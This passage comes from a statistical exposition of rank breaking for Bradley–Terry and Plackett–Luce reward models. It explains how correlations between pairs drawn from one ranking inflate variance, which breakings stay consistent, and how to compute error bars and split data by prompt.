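These correlations come from the shared impressions. When a beats b, the labeller probably had a better impression of a than usual and a worse impression of b. Response a then beats c with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and b beats c with probability 1/3.

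Unequal rewards change the numbers but not the signs:

| Two verdicts | Correlation, equal rewards | Correlation, strengths 2, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b, a beats c | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| a beats c, b beats c | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| a beats b, b beats c | −0.33 | −0.35 |

The values for equal rewards hold for Gumbel noise and for any other independent noise with the same continuous distribution for every response. Such noise makes all orders equally likely, which is the only assumption the calculation needs.

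Adding responses to the ranking does not change these correlations, because the relative order of a, b and c has the same distribution whatever else the labeller ranks. But each pair is then correlated with more of the other pairs. In a ranking of nine responses, each of the 36 pairs shares a response with 14 others.

### Disjoint pairs are independent

Under the model, two pairs with no response in common are independent. Whether a beats b depends only on the impressions u_a and u_b, and whether c beats d depends only on u_c and u_d. If the noise is independent across responses, the two outcomes are independent too. This holds for unequal rewards and any noise distribution, so it covers the wider class of Thurstone models, in which the labeller sorts items by quality plus independent noise.

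*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) uses this fact in a method called independence-preserving breaking. The method keeps only random disjoint pairs, which the analyst forms before looking at the ranking so that the choice cannot depend on the outcome. The resulting comparisons are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, so standard maximum likelihood theory applies.

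Hajek and colleagues also analysed full breaking, in which they knowingly treated dependent pairs as independent. For the case where each person ranks a random set of items, they proved upper limits on the error of both full breaking and disjoint pairs. The limit for disjoint pairs is only √2 times the limit for full breaking, and both are within a logarithmic factor of the lowest error that any method could achieve. But actual errors may not be proportional to these limits, so the limits don't establish how much accuracy an analyst loses by discarding most of the pairs.

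Independence also makes proofs easier. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents tests of whether two groups of people have the same preferences, and its guarantees for Plackett–Luce data use disjoint pairs. When everyone ranks the same d items, Rastogi and colleagues divide the rankings into batches of d and choose the disjoint pairs so that each batch compares every pair of items once. This needs fewer rankings than random pairing, by a logarithmic factor.

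### What a shared labeller adds

All of this assumes that the noise is independent across responses. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) need many independent comparisons of the same two items for their algorithm, so they propose asking for a ranking of K/2 copies of each. Under the Plackett–Luce model, every copy receives fresh noise, so the ranking yields K/2 independent comparisons. They doubt that a real person would behave this way, and suggest that the efficiency gain may be an artefact of the model. Someone who prefers one text to another will presumably prefer every copy of it.

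Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose that a and c are long responses, b and d are short ones, and all four are equally good on average. Half of the labellers place long responses 1 above short ones on the reward scale, and the other half place them 1 below. A labeller who prefers long responses picks a over b with probability 0.73, and likewise c over d. For the other labellers, both probabilities are 0.27. Across all labellers, each probability is 0.5, but the outcomes of the two comparisons have a correlation of about 0.21, even though the pairs share no response.

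Labellers seem to have persistent tastes. In the experiment on new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were about three percentage points more accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers whose rankings they had been trained on than those of other labellers.

A shared prompt has a similar effect when it is ambiguous, because a labeller who misreads it will favour all the responses that fit the misreading. But an influence that raises or lowers the labeller's opinion of every response equally, such as a bad mood, does not affect the ranking, which depends only on differences between responses.

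### The variance of the fitted rewards

Dependence between pairs matters most when an analyst wants to know how accurate the fitted rewards are. Suppose n labellers independently rank the same K responses, and the analyst fits one reward per response by full breaking, summing the loss over all pairs without dividing by the number of pairs.

At the true rewards, each ranking still pushes each response's reward up or down by the response's actual wins minus its expected wins. Let g be the vector of these K pushes and J its covariance matrix. Let H be the Hessian, the expected matrix of second derivatives of one ranking's loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

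The fitted rewards are those at which the pushes from all n rankings cancel. Moving the rewards by a small amount δ away from the truth changes the average push by about −Hδ, so cancellation requires

r_fitted − r_true ≈ H⁻¹ × (average of g over the n rankings)

The average of g has variance J/n, and therefore

Var(r_fitted) ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. However, H has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero fixes that constant.

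If the pairs were independent, J would equal H and the formula would simplify to H⁻¹/n, the variance that standard software reports for a Bradley–Terry fit. Han and Xu (2023) point out in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* that J does not equal H for full breaking.

The size of the failure is easy to calculate when all K responses have equal rewards. Each entry on the diagonal of H is the sum of σ(1 − σ) = 1/4 over the K − 1 opponents of a response:

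H_ii = (K − 1)/4

The matching entry of J is the variance of the number of wins. It includes the same K − 1 variances of 1/4, plus a covariance of 1/12 for each ordered pair of different opponents:

J_ii = (K − 1)/4 + (K − 1)(K − 2)/12 = (K² − 1)/12

This is also the variance of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to K − 1, since every place in the ranking is equally likely. The negative correlations found earlier do not offset the positive ones, because a response's own results are always positively correlated. If b loses to a, it is also more likely to lose to c.

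Dividing one entry by the other gives (K + 1)/3. The remaining entries have the same ratio, because the rewards are equal and each row of both matrices sums to zero. Hence J = (K + 1)/3 × H, and

Var(r_fitted) ≈ (K + 1)/3 × H⁻¹/n

Treating the pairs as independent understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3. This factor holds when the rankings are complete and have no ties, the true rewards are equal, the noise is independent for every response in every ranking, and n is large.

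Han and Xu derived a large-sample variance for any rewards, in a setting where the number of items grows and people rank different subsets. Setting all the rewards equal in their formula gives the same factor. The formula needs only the probabilities of verdicts on two or three items at a time, because the variance of a sum depends only on the variances of its terms and the covariances between pairs of them. By their count, the corresponding calculation for maximum likelihood on whole rankings takes 720 times as much computation when K is 8.

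The factor changes little when rewards are moderately unequal. In the running example, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, the sandwich formula gives the fitted difference between a and b 1.28 times the variance that independent pairs would imply, compared with 4/3 times for equal rewards. After 1,000 rankings, the standard error of that difference is 0.061, while a calculation that ignores the dependence gives 0.054.

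In reward modelling, unlike in this setting, labellers usually rank each response only once, and the rewards come from parameters that all responses share. The ratio of J to H is still (K + 1)/3 if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text and every ranking has K responses of equal reward, because the chain rule multiplies both J and H by the same features. For a neural network, whose features change during training, this ratio is only a rough guide.

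### How many independent pairs a ranking is worth

Dividing the number of extracted pairs by (K + 1)/3 gives the number of independent pairs that would lead to the same variance:

effective pairs = K(K − 1)/2 × 3/(K + 1)

The next table applies the formula to several values of K. Its last column shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true value if the analyst treated the pairs as independent.

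| Responses ranked | Pairs extracted | Variance understated by a factor of | Effective pairs | Random disjoint pairs | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 1 | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 2 | 87% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.33 | 6.4 | 3 | 80% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 10.8 | 4 | 72% |

The number of extracted pairs grows with the square of K, but the effective number grows by only about 1.5 for each extra response. Full breaking still carries 1.8 times as much information as keeping only disjoint pairs for K = 4 and 2.7 times as much for K = 9, and the ratio approaches 3 for long rankings. The correlated pairs are worth keeping, as long as the analyst does not count each one as a full independent comparison.

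The table also shows that ranking nine responses saves less reading than the eightfold figure suggests. The ranking gives as much information as 10.8 separate judgements, not the 36 used to calculate that figure. Making 10.8 separate judgements would take about 22 readings instead of nine, so ranking reduces the reading by a factor of 2.4 for the same information.

Correlation reduces the information in the extracted pairs even more when labellers only name the best response. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) considers comparing the chosen item either with each of the K − 1 others or with just one of them, drawn at random. When all responses have equal rewards, the same sandwich calculation shows that the K − 1 comparisons are equivalent to 2(K − 1)/K independent pairs, which is always less than two. For nine responses, the eight comparisons are equivalent to about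 1.8 independent ones. Each further comparison adds little because they all depend on the labeller's impression of the winner.

None of these figures include the effects of shared tastes and misreadings. If those effects make disjoint pairs agree more often than chance, the true effective number is even lower.

### Wider errors without bias

Dependence between pairs from one ranking makes the fitted rewards less precise than the same number of independent pairs would, but it does not by itself bias them. In a Plackett–Luce ranking, each pair taken alone follows its Bradley–Terry probability, so the expected gradient of its loss is zero at the true rewards. The expected gradient of the total loss is then also zero, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent.

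Han and Xu note that the rewards fitted by full breaking make each item's expected rank, averaged over the rankings that include it, equal its observed average rank. Matching average ranks is sensible even when the pairwise comparisons behind them are correlated. They conclude that dependence within rankings changes the variance of the fitted rewards, but that their distribution is still normal in large samples because the averaging is over independent rankings.

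*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) supports the same conclusion in a different setting. It estimates many users' preferences at once by assuming that they follow a few common patterns. For complete rankings of k items, it derives error bounds for ordinary rank breaking that are comparable to those for an estimator that uses each ranking as a whole.

Khetan and Oh blame the inconsistent estimates of naive rank breaking on ignored dependencies, but they are discussing partial rankings, where the labeller's answer can determine which comparisons the analyst can extract. A pair may then enter the data more often when one of its responses wins, which changes each response's probability of winning in the extracted data. Widening the confidence intervals would not correct this problem, which differs from correlation among a fixed set of pairs.

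### Error bars, tests and data splits

Analysts can account for correlated pairs by clustering by prompt, which means treating each prompt, with all its responses and comparisons, as one unit of data. To calculate a standard error with the sandwich formula, an analyst sums the log-likelihood gradients of all the pairs from each prompt, then estimates the variance of these sums across prompts. This method makes no assumption about how the pairs within a prompt depend on one another, so it also allows for correlation caused by an ambiguous prompt or by a labeller's taste within a single ranking.

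The bootstrap does the same without formulas. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, takes all the pairs from each one, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. For a reward model's accuracy on held-out data, this takes little compute because the rewards don't have to be recalculated. But it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. To find out how much the model itself would vary, a developer would have to retrain it on resampled data.

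Accuracy has a different variance inflation factor from the training gradient, because it combines the pairwise comparisons differently. If the labeller ranks K responses at random, the number of pairs that a fixed model orders correctly has variance K(K − 1)(2K + 5)/72. This is (2K + 5)/9 times the variance for independent pairs, or about 2.6 times for nine responses. Real labellers don't rank at random, so the bootstrap is safer than a fixed correction.

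Clustering by prompt doesn't account for all the dependence between pairs if each labeller ranks many prompts, because the same tastes affect all of that person's rankings. An analyst who wants to generalise to new labellers should resample labellers instead. With only a few labellers, the resulting error bars will be unreliable.

The same principle applies to significance tests. For general ranking data, Rastogi and colleagues use a permutation test, which pools the rankings from two groups and repeatedly redistributes them at random to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. They move whole rankings between the groups and break them into pairs afterwards, which keeps the false alarm rate at its set level with any method of breaking, even though the pairs are dependent. Shuffling individual pairs would scatter correlated comparisons across both groups, making chance differences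 look smaller than they are and producing too many false alarms. In 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, they found differences in taste by age, gender and region with both full breaking and random disjoint pairs.

Training and validation data also need to be split by prompt. If a developer splits the pairs at random, the training set may contain "a beats b" and "b beats c" while the validation set contains "a beats c", which follows from the other two. If the developer holds out a random 10% of the pairs from rankings of nine, about 73% of the held-out results follow from the training pairs of the same ranking. A network that has memorised which responses tend to win can score well on such pairs without having learned anything useful about new prompts, so the validation score could hide the kind of overfitting that the InstructGPT team observed. This mistake is easy to make when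 training files have one pair per row, because a random split of the rows separates pairs from the same prompt.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much data a developer has. If all of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 training prompts had nine responses and no ties, they would yield about 1.2 million pairs, but by the calculation for equal rewards, these would carry only as much information as about 360,000 independent pairs. With four responses each, the prompts would yield 198,000 pairs, equivalent to about 119,000 independent ones. This equivalent number measures only how well the data average out labellers' noise. Ten more comparisons on the same prompt give the model no information about other prompts, so a description of a dataset should include the number of prompts and the number of responses ranked for each, as well as the number of pairs.

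## Which sets of pairs recover the right rewards

Dependence between pairs makes the fitted rewards noisier, but it does not bias them if the analyst compares the same pairs whatever the ranking, as in full breaking. Methods that keep fewer pairs often let the ranking decide which responses to compare. Some of these methods still recover the right rewards, but others converge to wrong ones however much data the analyst collects. This section assumes that the labellers' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, so the right rewards are the ones in the model that generated the rankings. An estimator is consistent if it converges to those rewards as the number of independent rankings grows.

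### Full breaking of complete rankings

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs maximises a composite likelihood: a product of the likelihoods of parts of the data, here of pairs, as if the parts were independent. To see that this recovers the right rewards, write r* for the true rewards and p_ij = σ(r*_i − r*_j) for the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. By the race argument, i also ranks above j with probability p_ij in a Plackett–Luce ranking of any length. The expected loss of one ranking under candidate rewards r is therefore

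Σ_(i<j) [−p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) − (1 − p_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i)]

For a single pair, let p = p_ij and q = σ(r_i − r_j). The pair's term is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the term has its only minimum at q = p, where r_i − r_j equals the true difference. The true rewards minimize every pair's term at once, so any candidate that gets even one difference wrong has a higher expected loss. The minimum is therefore unique up to a constant added to all the rewards.

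For a, b and c with strengths 2, 1 and 1, the expected loss per pair is 0.655 at the true rewards. It rises to 0.693 if the model gives all three the same reward, and to 0.667 if it overrates a with a strength of 3.

By the law of large numbers, the average loss over n rankings approaches the expected loss as n grows. Both losses are convex functions of the rewards, and the expected loss has a single minimum once we fix the constant, so the rewards that minimize the average loss must approach the true rewards.

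If labellers rank different subsets of a collection, the proof requires a chain of overlapping rankings that links every item to every other. Labellers never compare responses to different prompts, so rankings alone cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another. A reward model still assigns rewards to both, and how those rewards compare depends on the parameters that all prompts share.

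With few rankings, the loss may have no minimum. After a single ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, it keeps falling as the three rewards move further apart, so no finite rewards minimise it. A finite solution exists only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has been ranked above some item in the other. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that with full breaking, their balance equations have a unique solution under exactly the same condition that maximum likelihood requires for the Plackett–Luce model. When labellers rank each prompt's responses only once, a model with a separate reward for every response never meets this condition. Reward models avoid the problem because they share parameters across prompts and their training is stopped early.

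### The same target as the listwise loss

The rewards that minimise the listwise loss also converge to the true rewards, since minimising it is maximum likelihood under the model that produced the rankings. Han and Xu prove that full breaking has the same target by comparing a Plackett–Luce model of the rankings with a model that treats every pair as an independent Bradley–Terry comparison. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to data drawn from the Plackett–Luce model. If the comparisons link all the items, the independent-pairs model closest to a Plackett–Luce model by this measure has exactly the same rewards.

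Even the closest model that treats pairs as independent doesn't match the distribution of rankings. In the running example, the divergence is 0.26 at the true rewards, and no other rewards make it smaller. It stays above zero because independent pairs can form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which pairs extracted from a ranking never do. Full breaking still recovers the rewards because its model gives each pair the right probability, even though it gives each combination of pairs the wrong one.

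Two estimators with the same target can still disagree on a small dataset. Suppose one labeller ranks E ≻ F ≻ G and another ranks G ≻ F ≻ E. Each response has beaten each of the others once, so full breaking gives all three the same reward. The listwise loss gives F a strength √2 times that of the other two, because under Plackett–Luce a response is more likely to come second twice if it is slightly better than the others. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) applies a weighted breaking to the same two rankings, counting each comparison with the first-place response as 1/3 and the comparison between second and third as 1/2. This gives F 1.5 times the strength of the others. All three methods are consistent, so these differences would shrink with more rankings.

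Han and Xu also prove that the largest error in any item's reward goes to zero as the number of items grows along with the number of rankings, both for full breaking and for maximum likelihood. The true rewards and the length of the rankings must stay bounded, and the items must appear in enough rankings. If every set of M items is equally likely to be ranked, each of n items needs to appear in slightly more than (log n)³ rankings. A response in a reward-modelling dataset usually appears in only one ranking, so this theorem gives no guarantee for a reward model. The reward model's accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes from one prompt to others.

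### The ratio condition

For a breaking that keeps only some of the pairs, let A_ij be the probability that a ranking yields a comparison that i wins against j. Response i's expected push, its wins minus the wins that the current rewards predict, is then

Σ_j [A_ij − (A_ij + A_ji) σ(r_i − r_j)]

Every term is zero at the true rewards if, for each pair,

A_ij / A_ji = exp(r*_i) / exp(r*_j)

Among the comparisons of i with j that the analyst keeps, i and j must win in proportion to their strengths. How often the analyst keeps the pair doesn't affect consistency, as long as the kept pairs link all the responses. A breaking can discard 90% of the comparisons between a and b and still recover the right rewards if it discards the same share of a's wins as of b's.

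Azari Soufiani and colleagues introduced this condition in 2013 and proved that it is both necessary and sufficient for their balance equations. By the argument above, it is also sufficient for the Bradley–Terry loss. It is less obvious whether the condition is necessary for that loss, because errors in different pairs might cancel. In 2018, Zhao and Xia noted that it was an open question which breakings are consistent for composite likelihood, and answered it for the Plackett–Luce model. They recommend breakings that follow the rule on positions described next.

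Weights may also depend on which two items the analyst compares, but they must be symmetric, so that a's win over b counts as much as b's win over a. A developer could double the weight of every comparison between two particular responses without introducing bias, but doubling it only when the longer one wins would introduce bias.

### The rule on positions

A breaking is a graph over the positions in a ranking. It is consistent under Plackett–Luce if every position that is compared with any lower position is compared with all lower positions, at equal weight. Different positions may have different weights, including zero, and these can be chosen for efficiency.

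The rule follows from the way the model builds a ranking from the top down. Suppose that the first k − 1 places are filled and a set S of responses remains, with total strength W(S). Response i takes position k with probability w_i / W(S), and it then beats everything else in S. The probability that i is in position k with j somewhere below it is therefore

Σ_S P(S remains) × w_i / W(S)

where the sum runs over all sets of the right size that contain both i and j. Exchanging i and j changes only the w_i in each term to w_j. The two probabilities are thus in the ratio w_i to w_j, which is the ratio condition. Adding up comparisons from several positions preserves this ratio, even if each position has its own weight.

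The equal weight matters because it ensures that i's win over j counts the same wherever j lands. If an analyst compares the winner of three responses with both losers but counts its win over the last-placed response twice, the ratio of a's weighted wins over b to b's weighted wins over a in the running example is 9/4. The true ratio is 2. If the analyst instead uses all three pairs and weights each by the difference in rank, because a larger gap seems to be stronger evidence, the ratio is 11/5.

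Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, proved the converse: no other unweighted breaking satisfies the ratio condition for all possible rewards. Their proof begins with the comparison of first place with last. For two responses i and j,

P(i first, j last) / P(j first, i last) = (w_i / w_j) × P(j last without i) / P(i last without j)

where "without i" means in a ranking of the other K − 1 responses. If i is the better response, j is more likely to come last than i would be in its place, so the second fraction is greater than 1 and the ratio is too large. For a and b it is (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2, which turns the true ratio of 2 into 3.

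For three positions, we can settle the remaining cases by elimination. If we remove one consistent breaking from another that contains it, what remains is also consistent, because the wins in both satisfy the same ratio and so does their difference. Comparing first place with both lower places is consistent. If comparing only first with second were consistent too, removing that pair would leave only first against last, which is inconsistent. The same reasoning rules out using only adjacent pairs, since removing them from full breaking also leaves first against last. Azari Soufiani and colleagues extend the result to longer rankings by induction.

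Full, top-k, bottom-k and position-k breakings all satisfy the rule, since each compares every position with either everything below it or nothing below it. Adjacent breaking fails for three or more responses, because it compares first place with second but not with third. The 2013 paper shows that adjacent breaking recovers the right rewards only when they are all equal. Comparing only the best with the worst also fails, as does using disjoint pairs of neighbouring positions.

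If an analyst compares only one pair of positions, the only consistent choice is the last two, even though the best responses usually matter most. The order of the last two results from a direct contest between the only responses left. In one example, the 2014 paper lists the first two positions as the safe pair for Plackett–Luce, which contradicts its own theorem and appears to be a slip.

A developer can drop the first-placed response from every ranking and use all the pairs among the others without introducing bias, since this is a bottom-(K − 1) breaking. Dropping the last-placed response does introduce bias. In the running example, it leaves only the comparison of first with second, and the ratio falls to 3/2. This difference comes from the Gumbel noise behind Plackett–Luce, and other noise distributions have different safe breakings.

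### How selecting on the outcome biases the rewards

The running example shows how large the errors can be. Response a ranks above b in 2/3 of rankings, so the ratio of a's wins to b's is 2. Each breaking keeps a share of each response's wins, and the ratio stays at 2 only if the two shares are equal. The table also gives the ratio for nine responses when a has a strength of 2 and the other eight have a strength of 1.

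| Pairs kept | Share of a's wins over b kept | Share of b's wins over a kept | Ratio, three responses | Ratio, nine responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Winner against each loser | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2 | 2 |
| Last two positions | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| First against second | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 9/8 |
| Adjacent | 5/8 | 3/4 | 5/3 | 11/9 |
| Each response against the last | 5/8 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 11/2 |
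| Best against worst | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3 | 9 |

Because the other responses are equally good, a Bradley–Terry fit to the kept pairs gives response *a* exactly the strength relative to the others shown in the last two columns.

Adjacent breaking keeps a comparison only if no response ranks between the two. Another response is more likely to fall between them when the better one wins than when the weaker one does. Here, adjacent breaking discards the comparison of a with b when the order is a ≻ c ≻ b, which has probability 1/4 and accounts for 3/8 of a's wins over b. It also discards the comparison when the order is b ≻ c ≻ a, but that accounts for only 1/4 of b's wins over a. Because a loses a larger share of its wins, its fitted reward is too low.

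Comparing each response with the last one has the opposite effect and exaggerates the difference between a and b. A pair is kept only when its loser comes last, and a weak response is more likely to finish there than a strong one. b is last in 5/8 of the rankings where it loses to a, while a is last in only half of the rankings where it loses to b. Comparing only the best with the worst exaggerates the difference further, because the winner must also come first.

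These errors grow with the length of the ranking. In a ranking of K responses where a has a strength of 2 and the others have a strength of 1, a is first with probability 2/(K + 1) and last with probability 2/(K(K + 1)). Wherever a lands, b is equally likely to be in any of the other K − 1 places. It follows that a is first and b last with probability P(a first)/(K − 1), and the reverse happens with probability P(a last)/(K − 1), so best against worst gives a ratio of K. By similar reasoning, adjacent pairs give

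(1 − P(a last)) / (1 − P(a first)) = (K + 2)/K

which approaches 1 in long rankings. For nine responses, the true difference in reward between a and b is 0.69. Adjacent pairs put it at 0.20, and best against worst puts it at 2.20.

All the breakings in the table still rate a above b, so a developer who only wants to know which response is better might not notice the error. Multiplying all the rewards by one number could correct a constant error in scale, but this distortion depends on K. In a dataset that mixes rankings of four responses with rankings of nine, best-against-worst pairs exaggerate the same difference more for some prompts than for others.

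Choosing pairs before seeing the ranking avoids these problems. If an analyst decides in advance to compare a with b, every ranking contributes that comparison, and a wins 2/3 of the time. Random disjoint pairs are consistent for this reason, but pairing first with second and third with fourth is not, because those pairs depend on the ranking. Han and Xu note that the relative order of any subset of the items also follows the Plackett–Luce model, with the same strengths. A developer with rankings of nine responses could therefore pick four at random and break the ranking of those four in any consistent way. Selecting responses by length or by the model that wrote them is also safe, since both are known before anyone ranks them.

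An analyst can use a ranking's outcome to choose pairs and still get consistent estimates if the choice is random in the right way. Pairing the winner with a loser drawn uniformly at random keeps the ratio at 2, because each loser is equally likely to be chosen wherever it finished. Always pairing the winner with the last-placed response gives a ratio of 3 from the same rankings. Filters based on a score gap are more like the second method. RLHFlow's filter for the SHP data selects clear wins and may exaggerate differences in a similar way, although the SHP scores are not Plackett–Luce rankings.

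With winner-against-loser comparisons, the analyst can even use earlier results to choose each set of items. Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, study a shop that repeatedly shows customers a small selection of products and wants to learn which to offer. The customer picks one product or leaves without buying, which counts as choosing an extra "no-choice" item. Their algorithm records a win for the chosen item over everything else on offer, then uses the tallies to decide what to show next. Once a selection is fixed, any two of its items still win with probabilities in the ratio of their strengths, so changing the selection between rounds does not bias the comparisons.

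Saha and Gaillard prove bounds on the error of the estimated win probabilities. The main term shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds in which both items were offered and one of them won. Rounds won by a third item add nothing to their comparison. Saha and Gaillard then estimate each item's strength from its odds against the no-choice item, whose strength they set to 1.

### Partial rankings and separators

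The 2013 proof that full breaking is consistent applies to complete rankings, where full breaking compares every pair. Khetan and Oh, citing earlier work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, write that full breaking has been shown to be inconsistent, but they are discussing partial rankings. By full breaking they mean extracting every comparison that the labeller's answer implies, which leaves out the pairs inside any unordered group. For complete rankings, they say that the usual pairwise methods achieve the best possible rate of error.

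In the running example, suppose that a labeller names only the worst of the three responses. If that is b, then a and c both beat it, so extracting every implied pair compares each of the other responses with the last. The ratio for a against b is then 5/2. If the labeller names only the best response, extracting every implied pair compares the winner with each loser, and the ratio is 2. The analyst uses all the available comparisons with equal weight in both cases, but the comparisons follow the rule on positions only when the labeller names the best response.

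Khetan and Oh's own example is a labeller who reveals the partial ranking

a ≻ {b, c, d} ≻ e ≻ f

where the order of b, c and d is unknown. To find the safe comparisons, they look for separators. A separator is a response that divides all the others into those known to rank above it and those known to rank below it, with at least one below. In this example, a is a separator with nothing above it, and e is a separator with four responses above and one below. Responses b, c and d are not separators because their order among themselves is unknown, and f is not one because nothing ranks below it. The safe comparisons are those between a separator and everything below it:

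- a beats b, c, d, e and f
- e beats f

The answer also implies that b, c and d each beat e and f. These six comparisons bring the total to 12, but they are unsafe because they compare the second, third and fourth positions with the fifth and sixth without comparing the second with the third or fourth.

Suppose one of the six responses has a strength of 2, the others have a strength of 1, and labellers always reveal this pattern. The six unsafe comparisons alone would give the better response a strength of 8/3, about 2.67. All 12 comparisons would give it 2.24, and the six safe ones alone would give it 2.

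Using separators can discard comparisons that the labeller revealed. In the fuller version of the example, the labeller also ranks b above c but leaves d's place relative to them open. This answer implies 13 comparisons, but b is still not a separator because its order relative to d is unknown. The comparison between b and c must therefore be discarded, along with the six unsafe ones. A labeller who names only the worst response produces no separator, so consistent rank breaking cannot use that answer, although maximum likelihood can.

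All comparisons from the same separator must have equal weight, but different separators can have different weights. Khetan and Oh also require the pattern of the answer to be fixed before the labeller responds. For example, a developer can ask everyone for the best response, the next three as an unordered group, the fifth and the last. Their analysis does not cover labellers who decide for themselves where to stop ranking, perhaps because the remaining responses all look equally bad. Similarly, the InstructGPT team dropped tied pairs, so the labellers' impressions of the responses determined which comparisons remained, and the consistency proof for full breaking does not cover this procedure.

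### Experiments with consistent and inconsistent breakings

In their 2013 paper, Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with full and adjacent breaking, both fitted using their balance equations. They ran 1,840 trials, drawing random strengths and generating up to 1,000 Plackett–Luce rankings from them. They used mean squared error to measure how well each method recovered the strengths, and Kendall correlation to measure how well it recovered their order. Kendall correlation depends on the share of pairs that the estimated and true strengths order the same way.

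Full breaking matched the mean squared error of maximum likelihood, and adjacent breaking did worse than both. Full breaking also ordered the items best, as measured by Kendall correlation, followed by maximum likelihood and then adjacent breaking. This is compatible with the theory that favours maximum likelihood, because that theory concerns the variance of the estimated rewards in large samples. By 1,000 rankings, full breaking and maximum likelihood no longer differed significantly in Kendall correlation.

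Adjacent breaking is inconsistent and also uses fewer pairs than the other methods in this comparison. A separate experiment on top-k breakings, which are all consistent, shows the effect of using fewer pairs. With 100 rankings of ten items, the mean squared error fell significantly with each increase in k from 1 to 7, which adds pairs. So some of adjacent breaking's error at small sample sizes is probably noise, and more rankings would remove that noise but not the bias.

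The team also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. Such data have no known true strengths, so they used the maximum likelihood fit to all 5,000 rankings as the reference. They then drew random samples of different sizes and tested how close each method came to it. Maximum likelihood came closest, followed by full breaking, and adjacent breaking did not converge to the reference. This reference favours maximum likelihood, which was bound to approach its own fit to the full data. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also believe that the Plackett–Luce model fits the sushi data poorly, in which case even full breaking need not converge to the same strengths. The experiment shows that the two breakings give different answers on real rankings, but not which answer better describes people's tastes.

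In a simulation with partial rankings, Khetan and Oh found that an inconsistent estimator could have a smaller error than a consistent one when there were few people. Each simulated person ranked 128 items drawn from a collection of 1,024 and revealed which items were in eight fixed positions, along with the unordered groups between them. The consistent estimator used the safe comparisons from the eight separators, with weights that Khetan and Oh had derived to reduce the error. The inconsistent estimator used the same number of comparisons, but drew them at random from all those that the answers implied and weighted them equally. The consistent estimator's mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people, as theory predicts. The inconsistent estimator's error stopped falling at that rate as n grew. Its advantage with few people came from its lower variance.

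## Weighting the pairs, and what full breaking loses

Under the rule on positions, the analyst can choose any weight for each position and the estimator stays consistent. Full breaking sets every weight to 1, which wastes some of the information in the rankings because it gives a labeller's early choices more weight than the Plackett–Luce model does. When the responses are equally good, it wastes about 6% of the information for rankings of four responses and 12.5% for rankings of nine.

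### The two gradients, stage by stage

The listwise loss has one term for each choice that the labeller makes on the way down the ranking. Suppose that m responses remain, with total strength W, and that response i takes the next place. The term for this stage is

−log(w_i / W) = log W − r_i

The derivative of log W with respect to r_j is w_j / W. Gradient descent therefore pushes the winner i up by

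1 − w_i / W

and pushes each loser j down by w_j / W. In both cases, the push is what happened (1 for taking the place, 0 for missing it) minus the probability of it. Hajek and colleagues write the gradient in this form. They also use the fact that each stage's pushes average to zero whatever happened in the earlier stages, so pushes from different stages are uncorrelated.

The pairs of full breaking fall into the same stages, since the response that takes a place beats the m − 1 responses below it. The pair in which i beats j pushes j down by

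w_j / (w_i + w_j)

and pushes i up by the same amount. Only the denominator differs from the listwise push. Multiplying the pair's push by (w_i + w_j)/W turns one into the other, for the winner as well as for the losers. The listwise gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients of the pairs, in which each pair's weight is its share of the strength still in the contest. These weights change during training, as the rewards change. Full breaking replaces all of them with 1.

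If all the rewards are equal, two responses out of m have a share of 2/m. A pair from the first choice, among nine responses, should then get a weight of 2/9, and the pair from the last choice, between two responses, should get a weight of 1. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the reward of a stage's winner in this case. Its last two columns use the stage weights discussed next.

| Responses left, m | Listwise loss | Full breaking | Pairs weighted by 1/m | Pairs weighted by 1/(m−1) |
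|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.89 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For a choice among m responses, full breaking produces a gradient m/2 times as large as the listwise loss does. A ranking of nine responses starts with a choice among all nine and ends with a choice between the last two. Full breaking gives the first choice 4.5 times as much influence, relative to the last, as the listwise loss does.

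### Stage weights

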